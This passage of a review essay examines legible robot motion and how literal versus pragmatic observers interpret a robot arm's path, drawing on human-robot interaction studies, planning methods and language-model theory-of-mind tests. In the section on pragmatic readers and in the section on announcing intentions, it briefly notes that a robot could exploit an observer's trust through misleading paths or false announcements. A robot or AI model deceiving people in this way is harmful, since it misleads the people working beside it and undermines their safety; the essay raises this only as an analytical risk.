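Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is what she did, and $Q$ is how well that action should turn out if the robot behaves as $m$ predicts. This is the same noisy-rational model, applied to the observer's actions instead of the robot's.

After tuning the model on ten people, Brooks and Szafir tested it on the other 92. It identified the right strategy 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and ranked it in the top two 79% of the time. It mostly confused the robot that stood still with the one that had a fixed goal, and the random robot with the chaser. People could safely pass close to the first two but had to keep away from the other two, so their moves showed little more than whether they thought the robot was dangerous.

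None of the four strategies involved communication, so the results don't show how people interpret signals. But the same method could in principle reveal whether someone takes a robot to be literal or legible, if the two beliefs lead her to act differently. In the three-goal example, suppose she starts work once she is more than half sure of the goal. After a right curve, both O0 and O1 would start. After a straight path, O0 would give the centre a probability of only 0.40 and wait, while O1 would give it 0.64 and start. Her actions would reveal what she believed about the robot only when it went straight.

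### Better results without noticing why

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) swapped the roles in *What Do You Think I Think?*, where people taught a virtual learner that tracked what its teacher thought it knew. The teacher sorted cards into two bins according to a secret rule. For example, red cards might go into one bin, blue cards into the other, and green cards into either. After each card, the learner made a statement about its current guess at the rule.

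Teachers can easily lose track of what a learner still doesn't know. A person teaching the red-and-blue rule may keep placing typical red and blue cards and forget to show that shape doesn't matter. The learner checked the teacher's choice of cards for signs of such an oversight. If it found any, it might say "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and add that the rule could still be about something else. Two simpler learners, which had no model of the teacher's beliefs, sometimes also gave two statements, to make the amount of feedback more comparable.

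The experimenters explained the task and the interface, and participants practised with a simple learner. Callaghan and colleagues don't report telling participants that one of the learners would model their beliefs. In the data from 30 participants, people chose more informative cards after this learner's two-part statements than after those of the other two learners. They also rated its feedback as more useful. But they felt no more confident in it, and many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

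Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people may teach such a learner better without being aware of it, even though some of its statements openly mentioned what it thought they wanted. Their study was about words and teaching, so it doesn't show how people would interpret a robot arm. But it does suggest that people can work better with a machine that models their beliefs without realising that it does, so the faster guesses and smoother walking in the tea and hallway studies aren't evidence that people recognised a signal.

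### The comparison that nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that a robot is trying to be legible changes how they interpret the same motion. Ho and colleagues tested this with human actors and found that the information had a small effect on accuracy. The effect could be larger with a robot if people are less likely to suspect a robot of communicating, or smaller if they don't know how a robot would communicate.

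The missing experiment could be simple. Everyone would watch the same videos of a robot arm reaching for one of three bottles, along either a bent or a straight path. One group would hear that the arm's movements are meant to help people guess its target, another that the arm takes the most efficient path, and a third would hear nothing about its motives. The efficiency group is needed because a difference between the other two could come from simply having an explanation. A check like Brooks and Szafir's would show whether people had understood what they heard.

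The video would stop halfway, and participants would divide 100 points among the three bottles. Asking only for their best guess would hide much of the difference, because O0 and O1 would often make the same guess with different confidence. The experimenters would wait until the end to ask why people thought the arm had moved as it did, to avoid suggesting the answer.

The straight paths would be the most informative. If participants reason as the formulas predict, learning that the robot is trying to be legible should add 24 points to the middle bottle after a straight path, but only 15 to the right-hand bottle after a right curve. Even with a cruder measure, in which each person makes one choice and picks each bottle as often as the formulas predict, about 67 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference for straight paths, compared with about 150 for curves. The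 straight paths would also help distinguish people who only look for odd movements from those who consider what the robot could have done.

Dragan and colleagues planned to study whether legible motion becomes more predictable as people get used to it. Similarly, a second version of the experiment could show people many complete reaches and let them find out for themselves how the arm moves, instead of describing the planner. If they learned only that the arm tends to curve toward its target, they would get better at inferring the target from a curve. If they also became more confident that the target was the middle bottle after seeing a straight path, they would have learned that the absence of a curve is also evidence about the target.

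## What goes wrong when the observer misjudges how the robot is choosing its motion?

A person watching a robot arm can make two mistakes about how it chooses its motion. She may take a deliberate bend in its path for ordinary reaching and learn less from the bend than she could. Or she may look for signals in the motion of an arm whose planner ignores her, and draw conclusions that the motion doesn't support.

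Milli and Dragan illustrate both errors with the roles swapped. A robot watches a person walk to find out whether the grass is fine to walk on. It already knows the pavement is. If the grass is fine, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either, but a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees her on the pavement. If it reads her literally, it gives a one in three chance that the grass is fine. That is too high if she was teaching, because she would have used the grass if she could. If it assumes she is teaching, it rules out the grass being fine, which is unjustified if she was just on her way somewhere.

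### What each error costs

The three-goal example shows the same thing with the robot as the actor. The table pairs the literal robot A0 and the legible robot A1 with the literal observer O0 and the pragmatic observer O1. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives the true goal, averaged over all trips. It is zero if she is always certain of the right goal, and −1.10 if she ignores the motion and gives each goal a probability of one third. The last three columns assume she starts work once she is more than 50% sure of a goal, and otherwise waits.

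| Robot and observer | Score | Starts correctly | Starts wrongly | Waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 with O1 | −0.78 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| A1 with O0 (under-reading) | −0.87 | 49% | 17% | 34% |
| A0 with O0 | −1.04 | 20% | 13% | 67% |
| A0 with O1 (over-reading) | −1.15 | 47% | 53% | 0% |

Over-reading is worse here than not watching. The literal robot goes straight on two thirds of its trips. On those trips, O1 gives the centre a probability of 0.64, but the robot is going there on only 40% of them, so she starts on the wrong task more often than the right one.

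An observer who under-reads the robot mostly loses time. O0 waits whenever the legible robot goes straight, although the centre would be a good guess. Even without knowing that the motion is legible, she gets about two thirds of the improvement that O1 gets from it. When the legible robot is heading for a side, the two observers have almost the same average score, so her whole loss comes from trips to the centre.

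In this example, O0 and O1 favour the same goal after every motion, so both errors change how confident she is but not which goal she thinks is most likely.

### Why under-reading ranks higher

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in any game where both partners receive the same payoff. If $U(A, O)$ is the payoff when actor $A$ meets observer $O$, then

$$U(A_1, O_1) \ge U(A_1, O_0) \ge U(A_0, O_0) \ge U(A_0, O_1)$$

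The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. O1 responds to A1 in the best possible way, so O0 can't do better with A1 than O1 does.
2. A1 improves on A0 when the observer is O0, so O0 does at least as well with A1 as with A0.
3. O0 responds to A0 in the best possible way, so O1 can't do better with A0 than O0 does.

The argument also applies at higher levels. When O2 observes the legible robot A1 and attributes one level too many to it, the average score is −0.98. When O1 observes A2 and attributes one level too few, the score is −0.46.

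In the best of the four pairings, the robot is wrong about the observer, since A1 plans for O0 but meets O1. This does no harm because O1 knows how A1 chooses its motion. The outcome can be worse when both sides are wrong. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes games in which two agents built on large language models had to coordinate their choices. When both reasoned one step ahead, each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither switched and they failed again. Across the tasks, coordination worked best when the agents' depths of reasoning were compatible.

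### The ranking doesn't settle which error to risk

Milli and Dragan take their result to suggest that literal interpretation may be the safer choice. But the two mismatched pairings differ in the robot as well as the observer. Part of the gap between them exists because a legible robot's motion is easier to interpret. An observer can't choose which robot she faces, so she needs to know how much worse each error would make her interpretation of that robot's motion. The proof establishes only that neither error can improve it.

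Under the logarithmic score, the observer loses 0.08 by under-reading and 0.11 by over-reading. If she must choose one reading, she should therefore treat the motion as a signal only when she is at least 56% sure that the robot is trying to be legible.

Different stakes can reverse this. Suppose a correct start earns one point, a wrong start loses 0.7 and waiting earns nothing. Starting on the centre after a straight path then roughly breaks even if the robot is literal, and usually earns points if it is legible. Over-reading lowers her score by 0.01 points per trip and under-reading lowers it by 0.14, although the four pairings keep their order. Literal reading is the safer habit when a wrong start could do serious harm, for example by putting her hand in the arm's way, but it may not be when hesitation is the bigger problem.

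### Whose reasoning has to be perfect?

The proof requires the observer to respond in the best possible way, but the actor only has to improve on what it did before. This suits Milli and Dragan's setting, where the observer is a robot that engineers can program to apply Bayes' rule and the actor is a person who may be far from perfect.

In legible motion, the roles are swapped, and the person has to meet the harder condition. To be a true O1, she must know which motions the robot could have made and how strictly it prefers informative ones, and she must combine the two correctly. Suppose she correctly believes that the robot is trying to be legible but thinks its planner uses a power of 4 when it uses 2. Her average score is then −0.97, which is worse than the −0.87 of O0, who doesn't know the robot is trying to be legible.

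The robot's side of the condition is easier to meet, but it can fail too. With a power of 0.5, A1 prefers informative motions so weakly that it moves almost at random. O0 then scores −1.11 with A1 and −1.04 with the literal robot. An observer who expects this weak signalling from a literal robot scores −1.06, so the order of the two errors also reverses. A planner that searches for the most legible path won't have this problem, but it could still fail to improve on direct motion if its model of what people find efficient is wrong.

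### A test on people who were teaching

To test the ranking, Milli and Dragan reused routes that Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people for the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. The routes were on a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, which allows eight combinations. One group earned points only for their own route, while the other also earned the points that a learner would win on a different grid after watching them. The teaching group visited a greater variety of safe tiles, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth.

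Two programs then inferred the combination from each route. One, the literal reader, modeled the person as trying to score points, with some noise. The other, the pragmatic reader, modeled her as also trying to raise the probability that the literal reader assigned to the right combination.

The pragmatic reader did significantly worse on routes from people who weren't teaching than the literal reader did on teachers' routes, as the theory predicts. But this comparison changes both the reader and the routes, and Ho and colleagues had already found that a standard literal algorithm learns more from teachers' routes.

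Comparing the two readers on the same routes is more informative. On the teachers' routes, the pragmatic reader's expected advantage did not appear. The literal reader did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant, so the data don't establish that literal reading is better with teachers.

That advantage is large in simulations where both sides follow the model. Fisac and colleagues simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes together. The pair made the right dish 97% of the time when the person chose her actions to inform the robot and the robot interpreted them that way, compared with 46% when she acted as an expert and the robot interpreted her actions literally. When her actions were much noisier, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the advantage was small even though both sides followed the model.

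Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, also found faster learning when they paired a pedagogical teacher with a "pragmatic" learner, both simulated robots that stack blocks. The learner trains itself to move in ways that make its own goals easy to infer, then uses its own way of moving to interpret the teacher. But it never represents the teacher as trying to inform it, so it isn't an O1, and its success is little evidence about over-reading.

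### How real teachers differed from the model

In Milli and Dragan's simulations, the pragmatic reader did beat the literal one when the teachers followed the teaching model exactly. The real teachers must therefore have differed from that model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them weren't teaching, so they checked which model described each person better. The literal model was better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was better for only 70.0% of the would-be teachers.

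When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic reader's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal reader's hardly changed. They also tried a version in which a person can switch between teaching and ordinary behaviour from one move to the next. An even split fitted the group as a whole best, and the pragmatic reader was still right 97% of the time. But individuals varied a lot, and when each was simulated with their own estimated split, the pragmatic reader's accuracy fell to 90% again.

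This explains only part of the result, because even at 90%, the pragmatic reader should have done better than the literal reader. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that these departures hurt the pragmatic reader more than the literal one.

A blend with only 1% of one model and 99% of the other fit the teachers' behavior far better than either model alone, perhaps because each pure model treats some moves that people really make as nearly impossible. A reader that relies on such a model can almost rule out the right answer because of a single slip by the teacher.

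Literal reading can also fail. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the other, or more. In the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Someone watching a robot whose planner looks only a few steps ahead could make the same mistake, even without treating any of its motion as a signal.

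### Better predictions, worse inferences

An obvious remedy would be to give the pragmatic reader a model that predicts people better. Milli and Dragan gave it the blend of the two models, but its accuracy on the real teachers' routes didn't improve. They use an example with nine observations to show that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. Here it is as a robot with two goals and three possible motions:

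| Goal | Curves left | Goes straight | Curves right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left (3 trips) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right (6 trips) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two hypothetical observers, Anne and Beth, both consider the goals equally likely before each trip. Anne expects the robot to go straight on a third of its trips to either goal, which matches the data exactly. Beth expects the same for the left-hand goal, but expects the robot to go straight on two thirds of its trips to the right-hand one. Anne is the better predictor, since her model gives the nine motions four times the probability that Beth's does.

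A curve reveals the goal to both of them, so only the three straight trips test their inferences. After a straight path, Anne gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while Beth gives the right-hand goal 2/3. Two of the three straight trips went right. Multiplying the probabilities that each observer gave to the true goals, we get

$$\text{Anne: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 \approx 0.125 \qquad \text{Beth: } \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.148$$

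Beth predicts the motion worse but infers the goals better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but the data contain only two straight trips to the right.)

Beth infers the goal better than Anne because two of her errors cancel out. She treats the two goals as equally likely, although six of the nine trips went right, and her mistake about straight paths happens to make up for this. If both observers had known how often the robot went to each goal, Anne would also have given the right-hand goal 2/3 after a straight path. The example proves that an observer can be better at prediction and still worse at inference, but not that this happens often.

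Even without errors that happen to cancel out, an observer can predict a robot's motion poorly and still infer its goal correctly, or the reverse. Someone may badly misjudge how fast an arm moves and still infer its goals perfectly, if its speed is the same for every goal. An observer who predicts the speed exactly may still mix up which way the arm curves for which bottle, and so infer the wrong one. A user who has got used to how an arm moves may therefore be no better at telling where it is going.

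The damage a slightly wrong model can do depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny biases in behaviour, chosen to do the most harm, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Improving the model of behaviour is therefore still worthwhile if those assumptions hold.

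### Over-reading by people

The readers in Milli and Dragan's test were programs. But the experiment in which some observers were told that their partner was trying to communicate used the same set of routes, so it can show whether people over-read. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) reports that half of the 464 routes came from people who had only been doing the task. For those routes, what the observers were told was false and could have led them to over-read.

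If people reasoned as O0 without this information and as O1 with it, the information should have helped them with teachers' routes and hurt them with ordinary ones. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect between the two kinds of route, and the estimates suggest that it helped slightly with both. They didn't find a difference in their later experiment with jumping tiles either.

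A sentence of instructions may not be enough to turn an O0 into an O1. People's literal reading may also be too cautious, in which case bolder conclusions could bring them closer to the truth. The literal observer in Ho and colleagues' 2018 simulations was somewhat similar. It assumed a noise setting of 3.0, which made the actor's behaviour seem much more random than it was, since the simulated actor who was just doing the task had a setting of 0.08. That observer wasn't responding in the best possible way, so the last step of Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't apply to it. In those simulations, pragmatic reading raised the probability of the right answer overall.

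The harm from over-reading is therefore clear in the formulas and in tests with programs, but these experiments didn't detect it in people. The experiments also used human actors, and observers may understand a human actor better than a robot arm.

### Does a pragmatic reader give the actor more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan with a different argument for pragmatic robots. They argue that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", such robots respond more to a person's cues and so give her more control over the outcome.

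In their block-building game, for example, a person can get the wide shape from a pragmatic robot by putting her block at the side, even when a literal robot would build the tall one whatever she did. But the same game also shows the cost of a wrong model. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, as both robots expect, and neither side makes slips. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

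| | Robot reads literally | Robot reads pragmatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person signals | 80% | 100% |
| Person doesn't signal | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot succeeds only 60% of the time with people who aren't trying to signal, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. The robot mistakes this for a signal and builds the wide shape. In this game, pragmatic reading does better than literal reading only if more than half of people signal. With Milli and Dragan's estimate of 70%, it would succeed 88% of the time, compared with 80% for literal reading.

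Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are therefore right that a pragmatic robot is more responsive even when its model of the person is wrong, but whether its responses help her still depends on how accurate that model is. They tested their method only in simulation, so they don't show how often real users would give the cues it relies on.

Part of their argument carries over to a person watching a robot. A robot heading for the middle of three goals can make its goal much clearer to O1 than to O0. O1 also gives up a mistaken belief more easily. Suppose the observer initially gives the right-hand goal a probability of 80% and each of the others 10%, and the robot then curves left. As O0, she still gives the right-hand goal 67% and the left-hand goal 25%. As O1, if she expects the signalling policy used so far, she gives the left-hand goal 47% and the right-hand goal 42%.

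When a person teaches a robot, the control her cues give her over it is good in itself, because she decides the goal. Control is less clearly good when the robot acts and she interprets, because a pragmatic reading gives the robot more influence over what she believes. This helps her if the robot is signalling honestly. But a literal robot heading right still curves left on one trip in ten, and O1 would then drop a correct belief. A robot trying to mislead her would also gain from this influence.

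## What should a robot do when its observer may know that it is trying to be legible?

Engineers usually can't tell whether the person beside a robot arm is a literal or a pragmatic observer, and she may switch from one to the other after a week of working with it. In the three-goal example, they don't need to know if curves take no effort, because the robot does best with either observer by always curving toward a side goal and always going straight to the centre. O0 and O1 both think the right-hand goal is most likely after a right curve, and the centre after a straight path. With this strategy, the robot's average score is −0.65 with O0 and −0.34 with O1, who here assumes a power of 2.

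The difference matters once curving takes effort. For a robot heading right, curving instead of going straight raises the log of the observer's belief in the right-hand goal by 0.69 for O0 and 1.44 for O1. If the effort of curving, on the same scale, is between these two numbers, the robot should go straight for O0 and curve for O1. Most of the gap comes from the straight path, after which O0 still gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.30 but O1 gives it only 0.18. An observer who expects signals, like O1, learns more from a curve but is also misled more by a straight path.

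### Limiting the exaggeration

The simplest option is to keep planning for O0 but stop the path from becoming too strange. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, explain why the planner needs a limit. With half the squared speed as the cost, the difference between the modelled costs of reaching two bottles grows steadily as the hand moves sideways. Swinging out a little further always makes the modelled observer more confident, so the planner never has a reason to stop. They therefore add a constraint:

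$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

The paths within the cost limit are called a "trust region" because the observer model is trusted only for these paths. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner makes only changes that raise legibility without raising the cost.

To find a good value for the limit $\beta$, Dragan and Srinivasa compared seven paths of a point robot heading for one of two goals. One path was direct, and the other six had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. The analysis covered 297 people, who each watched one slow video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Every limit from 20 upward gave significantly better scores than the direct path. The average score was highest at 40 and didn't fall significantly after that, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to.

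The averages hid a change in how people responded. At a limit of 320, they either guessed the goal near the start or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. This is why the follow-up with 90 people showed only the first half, and there the most exaggerated path did lower confidence compared with the path at 40. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for this difference, which must be a misprint, because the test statistic of 2.43 implies a value below 0.05.)

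Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the limit keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model fails, but that it doesn't repair the model. The value of 40 also comes from one simple scene and from people who had no particular reason to think the robot was exaggerating for them.

A pragmatic observer could probably infer the goal from a smaller bend. In the first example, the two bottles are 40 cm ahead of the hand and 20 cm apart, and we can use path length as the cost. O0 gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 75% when the hand is 10 cm forward and 20 cm to the right, on a path 31% longer than the direct one. Because the bottles are placed symmetrically, an O1 who assumes a power of 2 squares O0's odds. She reaches 75% when the hand is only 9 cm to the right, on a path about 5% longer than the direct one.

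This saving depends on her being an O1, since an O0 who sees the 9 cm bend gives the right-hand bottle a probability of only 63%. Even an O1 could misread the bend if there were a third bottle in the middle. If she has learned that the arm swings out 20 cm for the outer bottles, a 9 cm bend is closer to what she expects for the middle one. A very tight limit would be worse, because the arm would go almost straight to the right-hand bottle and she would think it was reaching for the middle one.

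She might also tolerate more exaggeration than the people in the study because, unlike them, she knows why the robot swings wide. No study seems to have measured whether people who know about the exaggeration need less of it or can tolerate more.

### Modelling what the person can see

The person may see the situation differently from the robot. Persiani and Hellström therefore convert the robot's own description of its task into the one the person probably uses to interpret its behaviour. Each description lists the possible actions, the relevant facts, the starting situation and the goal. The conversion, $T$, combines an estimate of how the person sees the task with an estimate of how she thinks the robot sees it.

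In their example, a scout robot searches for people in a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map doesn't show, but it scores each route as it would look on the commander's map. It chooses a route that crosses some of the obstacles and takes more effort than the easiest one, because this route stays away from the other rooms the robot might be heading for.

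To predict which room the commander will expect, the planner calculates a ratio for each one. It divides the length of the shortest plan for reaching the room by the length of the shortest plan that also includes what the robot has already done. The planner treats rooms with higher ratios as more likely. If the shortest plan has 10 moves and the shortest one that includes the robot's actions so far has 14, the ratio is 0.71. On a trip of 50 moves, the same four extra moves lower the ratio only to 0.93. A detour counts for less on a longer trip, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's formula depends only on the extra cost.

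Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner to produce up to 200 different plans for the true goal, then pick the plan with the best average legibility after subtracting a penalty for length. They tested this on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each. The table gives averages for 200 candidate plans, compared with the shortest plan.

| Penalty for length | Legibility score | Plan length |
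| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 per step | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 per step | 1.01 times | about the same |

In a block-stacking task, plans chosen without a penalty were about six times as long as necessary, because the robot could raise its score by repeating a loop of needless actions. The penalty therefore serves much the same purpose as Dragan and Srinivasa's limit.

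The benefit also depended on what the simulated observer could see. In a delivery task, the legibility score roughly tripled when the observer saw everything, but rose by 15% when the observer missed 80% of the details. In an intruder-detection task, there was no benefit when the observer saw everything, but a gain of 16% when the observer missed 80% of the details. A robot that misjudges what a person can see may therefore take a long detour with very little benefit.

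No people took part in these tests, and the modelled observer is still an O0. $T$ changes what the commander knows about the building, but she assumes that the robot is only trying to reach its goal efficiently. To model an O1, the planner would also have to compute the robot's legible plans for the other goals, because an O1 would interpret the robot's actions by comparing them with those plans.

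Even so, a robot could use $T$ with an O1 to identify detours that she will misinterpret. Suppose an obstacle that she can't see forces a robot heading left to curve right. O0 would still give the left-hand goal 0.20, but O1 would give it only 0.08. If the obstacle is on the robot's own map but not on its model of her map, the robot can predict this mistake before it moves and tell her about the obstacle.

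### Learning how people read the robot

Engineers could also learn what kind of observer a person is from data instead of deciding in advance. *SLOT-V* (2022) trains a neural network to estimate how strongly each point on a path suggests a given goal. It adds up these estimates along the path for every goal and converts the totals into probabilities. In principle, the training data could be people's guesses about where a robot is going.

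The training data came from four existing hand-written observer models. The network matched these models' judgements with 88% to 100% accuracy in tests that included new arrangements of goals. It needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which is too many for people to label by hand. The experiment therefore showed that one network can imitate several hand-written models, but it did not show that the network can learn how people interpret a robot.

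*SLOT-V* also can't fully represent an O1. It scores each goal separately, which helps it work with new numbers of goals but means that adding or removing a third goal never changes the relative likelihood of the other two. An O1's relative likelihoods do change. In the three-goal example, she considers the centre 3.6 times as likely as the right-hand goal after a straight path. Removing the left-hand goal lowers this to 2.8, because a robot heading for the centre could then curve left to show its goal. For an O0, the ratio is 1.3 in both cases.

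*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people predict a robot's general behavior rather than its exact movements. For example, someone driving beside an autonomous car thinks that it is merging or staying in its lane, and forms a rough expectation from that. The paper's network compresses a short stretch of driving into one of a small number of codes, then predicts the robot's next actions from the code and the current positions. Because there are so few codes, each has to represent a broad pattern. On a simulated highway, three of the codes corresponded to merging left, merging right and going straight.

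They tested the predictions on 22 people, who watched four complete interactions and part of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three actions from several starting positions. The network's predictions were significantly closer to people's than those of a standard network without the small set of codes. Both networks were trained on simulated driving, not on human predictions. Parekh and colleagues also found an advantage on recordings of real traffic, but there they compared the predictions with what the cars did, not with what people expected them to do.

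A person's idea of a legible robot might well consist of such patterns, for example that the arm swings toward its target bottle, or goes straight if the target is the middle one. A network could learn these patterns from the guesses of people who have worked with the arm, without the engineers needing to know how those people reason.

The data would go out of date, though. If engineers use the learned model to plan smaller bends, people will gradually come to expect smaller bends, and the model will describe how they used to read the robot. Parekh and colleagues haven't faced this problem because they leave planning the robot's motion with these predictions to future work. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the reverse approach, in which users learn to expect the robot's way of moving. That could keep the data accurate for longer, but only if the robot kept moving the same way.

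### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so one might be able to stand in for the observer without new data. A robot could describe its plan in words and ask the model how a person would interpret it. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 in 2023. It used 20 situations in which a robot's behaviour might be legible, predictable, as expected, or meant to hide its goal, and asked GPT-4 whether a human observer would see it that way. On the plain versions of these situations, GPT-4's answers were similar to those of 100 people.

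The agreement didn't hold when the text was changed slightly. One change added sentences about a label on the robot that read "Not a Legible Agent". GPT-4 then did worse on all four kinds of behaviour, although the sentences were worded so that they shouldn't affect the answer. Another change told GPT-4 that the observer couldn't see the robot, which should have changed its answer to "can't say". GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations.

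Verma and colleagues also showed 20 people a video of a real robot picking up a block and stepping to one side. The movement was legible to 90% of them, and 85% still called it legible when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the video was too blurred to see the robot, 75% chose "can't say". GPT-4 also changed its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but this is weaker evidence against it because the researchers had set the randomness of its output to the maximum.

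Newer models do much better on tests of nested beliefs. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 got perfect scores on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a test that goes up to fourth-order questions, which are about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. The models got these scores using a method that builds the first character's view of the story, then the second character's view from within the first, and so on. When they only reasoned step by step in words, they got between 59% and 85% of the fourth-order questions right.

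You et al. dispute what these scores mean. They went through Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions and found only three in which each layer of belief depended on a different event. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer was also the answer to a simpler question, such as where the object really was. In addition, 138 of the 600 questions in Hi-ToM appear twice with different answers marked as correct.

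They then wrote questions without shared events and tested four 2026 models on them. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. With extended reasoning, their average fourth-order accuracy was 60.5%. You and colleagues examined two smaller models more closely and found that they often left out a layer. In one of them, 75% of the wrong fourth-order answers were correct answers to a shallower question. A stand-in observer that left out a layer could give O0's interpretation when the engineers had asked for O1's.

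Accuracy improved when the language model only had to record who had seen each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from these records. With extended reasoning, this method got 83.2% of fourth-order questions right. On a set of 90 questions, the program made no mistakes once people had corrected the records, so the remaining errors came from turning the story into records, not from the depth of the nesting.

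Hi-ToM's shortcuts matter less for a robot, because a person beside it usually sees the same events as it does. But neither Hi-ToM nor the newer questions test whether a model can infer a belief from an indirect cue, which legible motion depends on. In both, characters learn where an object is by seeing it or being told, and they hold beliefs without degrees of confidence. You et al. leave out uncertainty and beliefs drawn from indirect cues, but a 9 cm bend is an indirect cue that should make an observer only somewhat more confident. Engineers also need a stand-in observer that makes the same mistakes as their users, not one with a perfect score, since people got few of the hardest questions right.

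### Announcing the intention

A robot that tells a person where it is going doesn't need to predict how she will interpret its path. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, tested this with a small mobile robot that crossed paths with people in a room. The people wore a device that gave one long vibration if the robot would go first and three short ones if it would let them pass. All 12 participants had learned these signals beforehand.

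In one condition, the robot used both the vibrations and motion planned with a model of how people would respond to it. In a second, it used only the planned motion, and in a third, it only avoided collisions. The table shows how often people walked in front of the robot, which was the right choice only when the robot was yielding.

| | Vibration and planned motion | Planned motion only | Collision avoidance only |
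| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In front when the robot yielded | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| In front when the robot went first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Motion alone conveyed "after you" fairly well, but not "I'm going first". A robot can clearly yield by slowing down early, whereas a robot that intends to go first just keeps moving, much like one that hasn't noticed anybody. The middle goal poses a similar problem because it has no distinctive detour. The vibration helped most with "I'm going first", where the improvement over motion alone was statistically reliable.

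Che and colleagues told people the robot's true intention after each of the first ten crossings, though they didn't explain how it would move in each condition. People could therefore learn what its motion meant, but on average half of them still walked in front of a robot that wasn't going to stop.

Their planner has to predict the person's response while she responds to the robot, which leads to the regress of "I know that you know". They stop it by assuming that she can foresee the robot's motion over the next three seconds and simply reacts to it. They also assume that she reads this motion literally, as an efficient way of either yielding or going first. A message then shifts her belief directly, but its effect fades. If yielding and going first are equally likely to begin with, her belief in the announced intention after a time $t$ is

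$$\frac{A e^{-t/M} + 1}{A e^{-t/M} + 2}$$

where $A$ sets the strength of the message and $M$ how long it lasts. With $A$ at 18, for example, her belief starts at 95%, drops to 88% when $t$ equals $M$, and is down to 65% when $t$ is three times as long. The fading allows for the chance that the robot has changed its mind.

In a simulation, a robot announced that it would go first and then slowed down to yield. The modelled person believed the message at first, then changed her mind as she watched the robot. The simulation doesn't show whether real people would do the same. Sending a false message takes even less effort than following a misleading path, so an announcement helps only if the person already has reason to trust the robot.

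The planner also penalizes each message, because frequent messages are annoying, and sends one only when it is unclear who should go first. A person who knows this could infer from the lack of a vibration that the robot probably thinks the situation is obvious, just as O1 learns from a missing curve. Che and colleagues' model doesn't include this inference, since only the most recent message affects the person's belief. If the robot thinks it is obvious that it will go first, but the person thinks she will, its silence could make her more confident in her mistake.

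A robot's announcement removes the guesswork only if it states the goal. If a robot arm announces only that it swings toward the bottle it is reaching for, the person still has to interpret each path. Announcing the goal every time avoids this, but she has to be able to notice the announcement while she works. She may not hear speech in a noisy kitchen, and she can't see a light behind her.

After the arm announces the right-hand bottle, it can safely take the shortest path if the observer heard the announcement. If she missed it and expects the arm to bend toward outer bottles, the straight path will make her think the arm is going for the middle one. The robot should therefore keep at least part of the bend unless it can tell that she heard, even though the bend will usually give her no new information.
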